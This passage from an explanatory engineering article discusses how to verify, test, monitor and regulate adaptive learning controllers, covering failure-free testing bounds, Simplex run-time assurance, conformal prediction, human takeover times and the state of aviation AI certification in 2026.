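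The faster alternative is bound propagation, which passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer. It also loses track of how quantities depend on each other. If a network calculates the same quantity between 0 and 1 twice and subtracts one copy from the other, the result is always zero, but simple interval bounds give a range from −1 to 1. More refined methods keep track of some of these relations. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) uses one such method, CROWN, during training, so that the controller learns to be safe in a way that CROWN can confirm.

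The difficulty of verifying a system depends on the number of state variables, the network's depth, the time covered and the precision required, so a record for the largest verified system would mean little by itself. Some published examples are small. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025), a vehicle with three state variables steers around three obstacles. The method works backwards from the target to find, for each step, a set of states from which the controller can still get the vehicle there safely. The controller stays fixed while the vehicle moves.

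### Beliefs and measurement errors

Software can store a measurement together with its error, such as 880 ± 40 milliseconds, in an uncertain data type. Adding two such values also combines their errors, and comparing them gives the probability that one exceeds the other instead of a yes or no. This suits measurement errors, which engineers can estimate by repeating the measurement.

People's beliefs are harder to represent. Cámara and colleagues describe two people responsible for the news site. John trusts its sensors, but Eva knows that they have been running for too long and have become imprecise. Subjective logic represents each person's opinion as three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. It then merges the opinions with a fusion operator. Two common operators give different results for these invented opinions on whether the sensors are reliable:

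| Opinion | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Eva | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Combined as independent evidence | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Combined as shared evidence | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

If John and Eva formed their opinions from the same records, the first operator counts that evidence twice and makes the result too certain. Both operators also give more weight to John because he is less uncertain, even though Eva knows something he doesn't. Whatever formula is used to merge their opinions, someone still needs to ask Eva why she disagrees.

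Combining the merged opinion with a measurement error is still an open problem. Suppose a reading of 880 ms has a standard error of 40 ms, which gives about a 4% chance that the true value exceeds 950 ms. Treating half of the uncertainty as belief gives a probability of about 0.78 that the sensors are reliable. Distrust in a sensor shouldn't make a hidden problem less likely, so it makes no sense to multiply 4% by 0.78 and reduce the chance to 3%. A better calculation also includes the case where the sensors are unreliable. If their standard error is then 200 ms, the overall chance is about 11%. But neither John nor Eva supplied the 200 ms figure, and the three numbers in an opinion can't represent it.

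Other methods are hard to combine for similar reasons. Cámara and colleagues note that statistical analysis of a sensor usually produces a range of values, whereas many reliability models require a single probability for each step. Using the worst value for every input avoids this mismatch but can make the result useless. For example, doubling each of ten factors to be safe makes the bound on their product about a thousand times too high.

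### What adaptation adds

All of these models can describe an adaptive system, but only if they include its learning rule and memory. The learning thermostat's state must include the temperature error, the current gain and the two running totals used to estimate *b*. If each quantity has 20 levels, a model of the fixed thermostat has 20 states and a model of the learning one has 20⁴ = 160,000. A network with 1,000 adjustable weights would have about 10³⁰¹ combinations even if each weight could take only two values.

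The guarantee also depends on future data. A proof about the thermostat's gain today doesn't cover the gain it will learn tomorrow, from readings that depend partly on what it does today. *Realizing the Promise of Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Sarathy, Baruah and colleagues, describes this problem in aviation. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had developed rotorcraft that learned the limits of safe descent in flight and used reachable sets to stay within them. But certification methods at the time could not handle a control law that changed and was unknown in advance.

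### Limiting what a system may learn

A designer can avoid predicting future data by proving that every set of parameters in a region is safe and then keeping the system inside that region. For the thermostat, any gain between 1.25 and 1.75 reduces a four-degree error to below one degree within half an hour, for every value of *b* from 1/6 (screen in place) to 1 (door closed). If the thermostat moves each newly learned gain to the nearest value in the safe range of gains, the failure from the first section cannot occur, whatever the readings. But a fixed gain of 1.5 also meets the requirement in all these conditions, so learning adds little in this case.

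Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to neural networks in *Provably Safe Model Updates*. Their program looks for a large region around the present weights in which the network still meets a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an old task. If an update would take the weights outside this region, the program moves them back inside. The updated network is therefore guaranteed to meet the requirement whatever new data it is trained on, including data chosen by an attacker. In tests that included image recognition and hate speech detection, the method matched or beat ordinary ways of preventing a network from forgetting what it had learned.

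The guarantee holds only if the original network meets the requirement. If the requirement concerns an average over all possible inputs, a finite sample leaves some probability that the guarantee is wrong. The method also does not guarantee how well the network learns the new task. After several tasks, the weights must stay inside the regions for all of them at once, which may leave little room for learning.

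Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) extend the method to reinforcement learning in *SafeAdapt*. *SafeAdapt* requires a label on every action that could lead directly to an unsafe state, such as a step that could end in a hole in the ice. The program then finds a region of weights in which the agent's preferred action is safe in every state where some action is dangerous. In two small grid worlds, agents whose weights were kept in this region stayed safe on the original task while they learned a new one, whereas agents trained with an ordinary method that only discouraged large changes could stop avoiding the dangers.

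This guarantee doesn't require a model of how the world responds, but it requires correct labels and a finite or discretised set of states. It also assumes that the agent always takes its preferred action, so it doesn't cover an agent that still explores at random. Most importantly, it covers only the original task, so it doesn't apply to a hole that is in a different place in the new task.

### Limiting when a system may change

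The aircraft with two modes showed that switching between stable controllers can destabilise a system. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* by Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026) therefore allows a new neural controller to take over only when the system is close enough to its target. For the *i*-th update, the distance |*x*| must satisfy

|*x*| ≤ *r*ᵢ ÷ (*γ*(*F*) × (*γ*(*M*ᵢ) + 1)).

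Here *γ*(*F*) bounds how much the plant can amplify its inputs, and *γ*(*M*ᵢ) does the same for the new controller. The numbers *r*ᵢ together limit the total disturbance that the updates may cause. If signals are measured by their total energy, the sum of *r*ᵢ² must be finite. For example, with *γ*(*F*) = 5, *γ*(*M*ᵢ) = 3 and *r*ᵢ = 1/*i*, the distance must be at most 0.05 for the first update and at most 0.005 for the tenth.

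Under these conditions the system stays stable after any number of updates, with no minimum time required between them. The controller doesn't have to be the best available, so a computer can stop optimising early.

The proof assumes that the plant is already stable, or that another controller has stabilised it, and that the designer knows an upper limit on *γ*(*F*). With the energy measure, it also assumes that disturbances eventually die away, but a steady wind does not. The rule is least helpful after serious damage. An aircraft that has lost part of a wing may be far from its target and need a new controller at once, but the rule would keep the old one. The damage might also have made the assumed limit on *γ*(*F*) wrong.

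### Repairing a proof during operation

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a system can also update its safety proof, called a barrier certificate, when conditions change. When a new unsafe region appears, the method repairs the certificate only around that region and keeps the rest. If this fails, it changes the controller and the certificate together, and retrains part of the system if necessary. Local repair saves time, but the old certificate doesn't cover the new danger until the repair is complete, so a moving vehicle needs enough distance or a safe way to wait.

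The controller in *Neural Barriers* (2026) learns how disturbances differ from its model and adjusts its safety margin accordingly. In physical experiments with turbulent wind, it passed closer to obstacles than one existing method, avoiding unnecessary detours, and violated the safety limit less than another. As it collected data, it adapted to the turbulence and became less cautious. A warm start with prior data made it noticeably steadier at the beginning of the flight, which suggests that such data matter most before the controller has learned much about the current wind.

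## Testing, run-time limits and human supervision

A controller that becomes less cautious as it collects data no longer quite matches the one engineers tested before take-off. The tests still provide some evidence about it, but the strength of that evidence depends on assumptions that adaptation can break.

### How much failure-free testing proves

Suppose a system passes *n* independent trials, each with the same unknown probability *p* of failure. The chance of passing all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

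(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 trials. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a billion hours, the engineer needs about three billion failure-free hours. That is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 34 years on 10,000 machines running day and night. If one failure occurs during the test, the required time rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

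Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by estimating the wait for a failure. If a system fails on one in a billion ten-hour missions, testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure. One failure is also too little evidence to judge reliability. A test that ends at the first failure and wrongly rejects only 5% of good systems would, more than half the time, accept a system that fails ten times as often.

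They also examine two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Using data from six experimental programs, they calculate that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The other is to run three separately written versions and take a majority vote of their outputs. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million executions. The probability that the vote fails is then about one in 100 million per hour if the versions fail independently, but it could be as high as 1% if they don't. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

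Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that one can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Both views fit the arithmetic. Checking a target of one failure in 1,000 uses takes only 3,000 tests. Butler and Finelli themselves calculate that 16 days of testing could be enough for an extremely reliable system that receives one input a month, if a tester can try an input in a tenth of a second. Testing at that rate would save no time for a flight control system, which receives ten or more inputs a second.

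### What learning does to the test result

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent, the system doesn't change, and the test conditions match those in use. Random behaviour alone doesn't violate these assumptions, as long as the system makes fresh random choices in every trial. Repeating a run 3,000 times with the same random seed counts as only one trial.

Learning causes more problems. Suppose the learning thermostat learns a bad gain in one home out of 100 and then fails every morning in that home.

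| Test without a failure | Bound from 3/*n* | What the test establishes |
|---|---|---|
| One unit on 3,000 mornings | 0.1% | Very little, because 99% of units would pass |
| 3,000 factory-fresh units on one morning each | 0.1% | Nothing about learned gains |
| 300 units from different homes on one morning each | 1% | A valid bound for homes like these |

The first two tests are ten times larger than the third but give a false bound. Butler and Finelli note that if the failure rate changes over time, testers must put the system into a random state typical of each moment that matters and test it there. They consider this unrealistic, since testing a system with a constant failure rate is already too slow.

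Treating a whole service life as one trial is one way to restore the first two premises. Each simulated unit starts with its factory settings and learns from its own random history. It then takes 3,000 ten-year histories to show that fewer than one unit in 1,000 fails within ten years. These simulations are easy to run for a thermostat but need a lot of computing for an aircraft.

The third premise remains a problem even then. In a feedback loop, the controller's actions affect the conditions it later operates in, so a recording made with the old controller may not show the conditions the new one will encounter. The simulation has to reproduce how the surroundings respond, and its errors carry over into the bound.

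### Looking for failures on purpose

Testers can look for failures systematically with combinatorial tests, which cover small sets of conditions. This approach suits the NIST finding that most recorded failures need only one or two conditions. But if 180 tests cover every pair of settings and all pass, that does not show that the failure rate is below 3/180, because the 3/*n* rule needs a random sample of real use and these tests are chosen for variety.

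A targeted search uses the result of each simulation to choose the next. In adaptive stress testing, an algorithm varies the disturbances and scores each run by how close it came to failure and how likely its disturbances were. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid other aircraft, and found simulated encounters that still ended in near collisions. Engineers can use such cases to correct the design. The search doesn't measure how often the failures would occur, and a search that finds no failures may have missed them.

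Importance sampling can estimate how often a system fails. Suppose a severe gust strikes on one flight in 100,000 and causes a failure one time in ten, so the system fails on one flight in a million. Estimating this rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 million ordinary simulations. If every simulation includes the gust, 900 are enough, because the engineer can multiply the measured failure rate by the known frequency of gusts.

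Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated cars to make dangerous manoeuvres around an automated car at critical moments, and weighted the results to correct for this. They report that the method made evaluating the car's safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The speed depends on knowing which conditions are dangerous. If gusts are ten times as common as the engineer assumes, the estimate is ten times too low, however many simulations are run. If every simulation starts with the controller at its factory settings, the estimate, however precise it looks, again leaves out failures that occur only when the controller has learned a bad gain.

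### A monitor, a switch and a backup

*Run-time assurance* limits what a system can do instead of trying to predict everything it might do. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It combines an untrusted controller, which may learn or behave unpredictably, with a simpler backup that engineers have verified. At each step:

1. The untrusted controller proposes an action.
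2. A monitor calculates every state that this action could lead to before the next check, given the permitted disturbances.
3. If the backup could keep the system safe from all of those states, the monitor allows the action.
4. Otherwise the monitor switches control to the backup.
5. Once the system is well inside its safe range, the monitor may return control.

Let *R* be the set of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the system safe and within *R*. If *F*(*x*, *u*) is the set of states that action *u* could lead to from state *x*, then the monitor allows *u* only when

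*F*(*x*, *u*) lies entirely inside *R*.

A system that starts in *R* therefore stays there, whatever the untrusted controller has learned. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not the untrusted controller.

This argument fails if the monitor shares the controller's fault. Suppose the controller proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one dangerous action in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in ten million hours. But if 1% of the dangerous proposals come from a faulty sensor that also causes the monitor to miss them, one gets through about every 100,000 hours. Giving the monitor its own sensor helps. Having another team write the monitor's software helps less than one might hope, because separately written programs can fail on the same difficult inputs, as Knight and Leveson found.

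The monitor may also switch too late. Suppose a car approaches a stopped lorry at 10 metres per second. The backup can brake at 5 metres per second squared, which stops the car in 10 metres, and the switch takes a tenth of a second, which adds another metre. The designer sets the monitor to switch when the measured distance is 12 metres.

| Situation | True distance at the switch | Distance needed | Result |
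|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 12.0 m | 11.0 m | Stops |
| Sensor reads 0.8 m too far | 11.2 m | 11.0 m | Stops |
| Braking 8% weaker | 12.0 m | 11.9 m | Stops |
| Both | 11.2 m | 11.9 m | Hits the lorry at 9 km/h |

This is a new failure mode in the safety system itself. A switching distance of 13 metres would remove it. But if the designer adds a generous allowance for every uncertainty, the backup will take over so often that the more capable controller will be of little use.

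The third weakness is repeated switching. The backup slows the car, the monitor returns control to the untrusted controller, which accelerates, and the backup takes over again. This can destabilise the system, as happened with the two-mode aircraft. A dwell time helps, but it should apply only to the return to the untrusted controller, so that it never delays the backup.

The designer must also decide whether an adaptive controller keeps learning while the backup is in control. The simple adaptive law described earlier raises the gain whenever there is an error, even if the controller's commands have no effect. The controller could then take over again with a much higher gain. Pausing learning while the backup is in control avoids this.

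### A range that is right on average

A monitor that predicts the movement of other vehicles needs to know how wrong its predictions could be. *Conformal prediction* takes a range around each prediction that would have contained, say, 90% of past outcomes. This works if future errors resemble past ones. Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed *adaptive conformal inference* for data that change. After each prediction, it updates the miss rate *α*ₜ that it uses to set the next range:

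*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − *m*ₜ).

Here *α* is the intended miss rate, *γ* is a step size, and *m*ₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. With *α* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.02, a miss lowers *α*ₜ by 0.018, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.002, which narrows the range slightly. The changes balance when there is one miss for every nine hits.

Adding up *T* updates gives

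average miss rate − *α* = (*α*₁ − *α*ₜ₊₁) ÷ (*γT*), with *t* = *T*.

*α*ₜ cannot go far below 0 or far above 1, because below 0 the range includes every possible outcome and cannot miss, and above 1 it is empty and always misses. The right-hand side therefore shrinks as *T* grows. If *α*₁ is 0.1, the average miss rate is within 4.6 percentage points of 10% after 1,000 predictions, and within about half a point after 10,000.

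The proof makes no assumption about where the data come from, so it holds even when the predictions affect the outcomes, which is unusual for a statistical guarantee. But it guarantees only average coverage, not coverage at any single moment. If gusts occur 10% of the time and the range misses during every gust but at no other time, average coverage is 90%, even though the range is wrong whenever accuracy matters most. A useless method could achieve the same average by giving a range that includes every possible outcome nine times out of ten and an empty range the tenth time. An engineer should therefore check the width of the ranges and count the misses in dangerous conditions separately.

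### The person in charge

When a monitor has no suitable backup, designers often rely on a person. People can recognise problems that nobody listed in advance, but they need time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control from an automated car at about 110 km/h. With no emergency to hurry them, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres in the shortest time and 800 metres in the longest. Drivers may react faster in an emergency, but they can take hold of the wheel before they understand the situation.

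People are also poor at watching for rare failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had participants carry out flight tasks while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants noticed fewer of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. This is a problem for systems that improve through learning, because supervisors have less reason to pay attention as failures become rarer.

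Frequent false alarms cause the opposite problem. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is dangerous, and an alarm detects 99% of the dangerous situations but sounds in 1% of the safe ones. Only about one alarm in 100 is genuine, so an operator may reasonably start to ignore them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) lists both over-trust and under-trust among the challenges of artificial intelligence (AI), and warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

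The supervisor's knowledge can also go out of date. A pilot who learned how a controller behaves last month may misjudge it after it has adapted. The division of work can change too. In the most flexible arrangement covered by EASA's 2024 guidance, a pilot and an AI system can reassign tasks between them during the flight. In EASA's example, the system manages speed while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude. The pilot must then always know who is responsible for what, which may be difficult, since the X-15's pilot seems to have misread even a single display with two modes.

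A designer can treat these limits like any others. If an operator needs up to 25 seconds, the system must stay safe for at least that long without help. Tests should include operators who are busy, bored or used to an earlier version.

### Aviation rules in late 2026

One of the guiding principles in the US Federal Aviation Administration's AI safety roadmap (FAA, 2024) is to distinguish *learned* AI, which stays fixed in operation, from *learning* AI, which keeps adapting. The FAA warns that learning systems may adapt in ways that weaken "their original safety profile" (quoted in Military Aerospace, *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*).

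The more detailed European and industry documents mostly deal with learned systems:

| Document | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Published March 2024, not binding | Models frozen at the time of approval, with no online learning |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Published for comment in November 2025 | General specifications for trustworthy AI, linked to the EU AI Act |
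| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Comments closed in August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation |
| Joint standard ARP6983/ED-324 | Still a draft | Non-adaptive models trained on labelled examples |

EASA also limits how critical a function can be if it depends on machine learning. Aviation engineers assign development assurance levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. EASA will initially accept models trained on labelled examples only at level C or below, and models trained on unlabelled data only at level D.

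EASA's general specifications won't be enough by themselves. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to the rules for particular parts of aviation. EASA (2026) describes Proposed Issue 3 as the last concept paper in its current roadmap. The paper covers reinforcement learning, but that does not by itself permit learning in service, because engineers can train a controller by reinforcement learning and freeze it before the first flight.

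The joint standard comes from SAE International, an engineering body, and EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers functions up to level C and excludes online learning to limit risk. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and lists a study, expected by mid-2027, of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

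Aviation therefore has no finished route for approving a system that keeps learning in service, at least in these documents.

### Should learning stop before deployment?

Freezing a model prevents its parameters from drifting, so earlier tests remain relevant. It also lets investigators examine the same model that was flying and gives pilots a stable system to get used to. Freezing fits the way regulators work, too. SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. A model that keeps learning could move from the first group to the second after approval without anyone making a decision.

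The argument against freezing a system is that its environment keeps changing. The thermostat with a fixed gain of 1 met its requirement until somebody put a screen in front of the unit. A frozen model can likewise become less accurate as traffic, equipment or weather patterns shift. Freezing keeps the system the same as the one tested, as the 3/*n* rule requires, but the rule also requires the tests to represent the conditions in use, and they gradually stop doing so.

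Manufacturers can compromise by freezing each version and updating it from time to time. Suppose that the expected number of failures per month rises by *c* for every month since the last update, and that each update adds *u* expected failures through new mistakes. If the manufacturer updates every *T* months, the extra failures per month average

*cT*/2 + *u*/*T*,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*u*/*c*). With *c* = 0.0001 and *u* = 0.02, the best interval is 20 months. Updating every month would cause about ten times as many extra failures, and updating every ten years about three times as many. Better testing lowers *u* and so makes more frequent updates worthwhile. If the surroundings change faster, *c* rises and the best interval shortens.

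Periodic updates cannot help with a change that becomes dangerous within seconds, such as damage to a wing. If one fixed controller can handle every condition in the stated range, as a gain of 1.5 did for the thermostat, there is little reason to accept the extra uncertainty of learning in service. If no fixed controller can, the designer has to compare the known hazard of freezing the controller with the risk of letting it adapt only within tested limits, under a monitor that doesn't depend on what the controller has learned.
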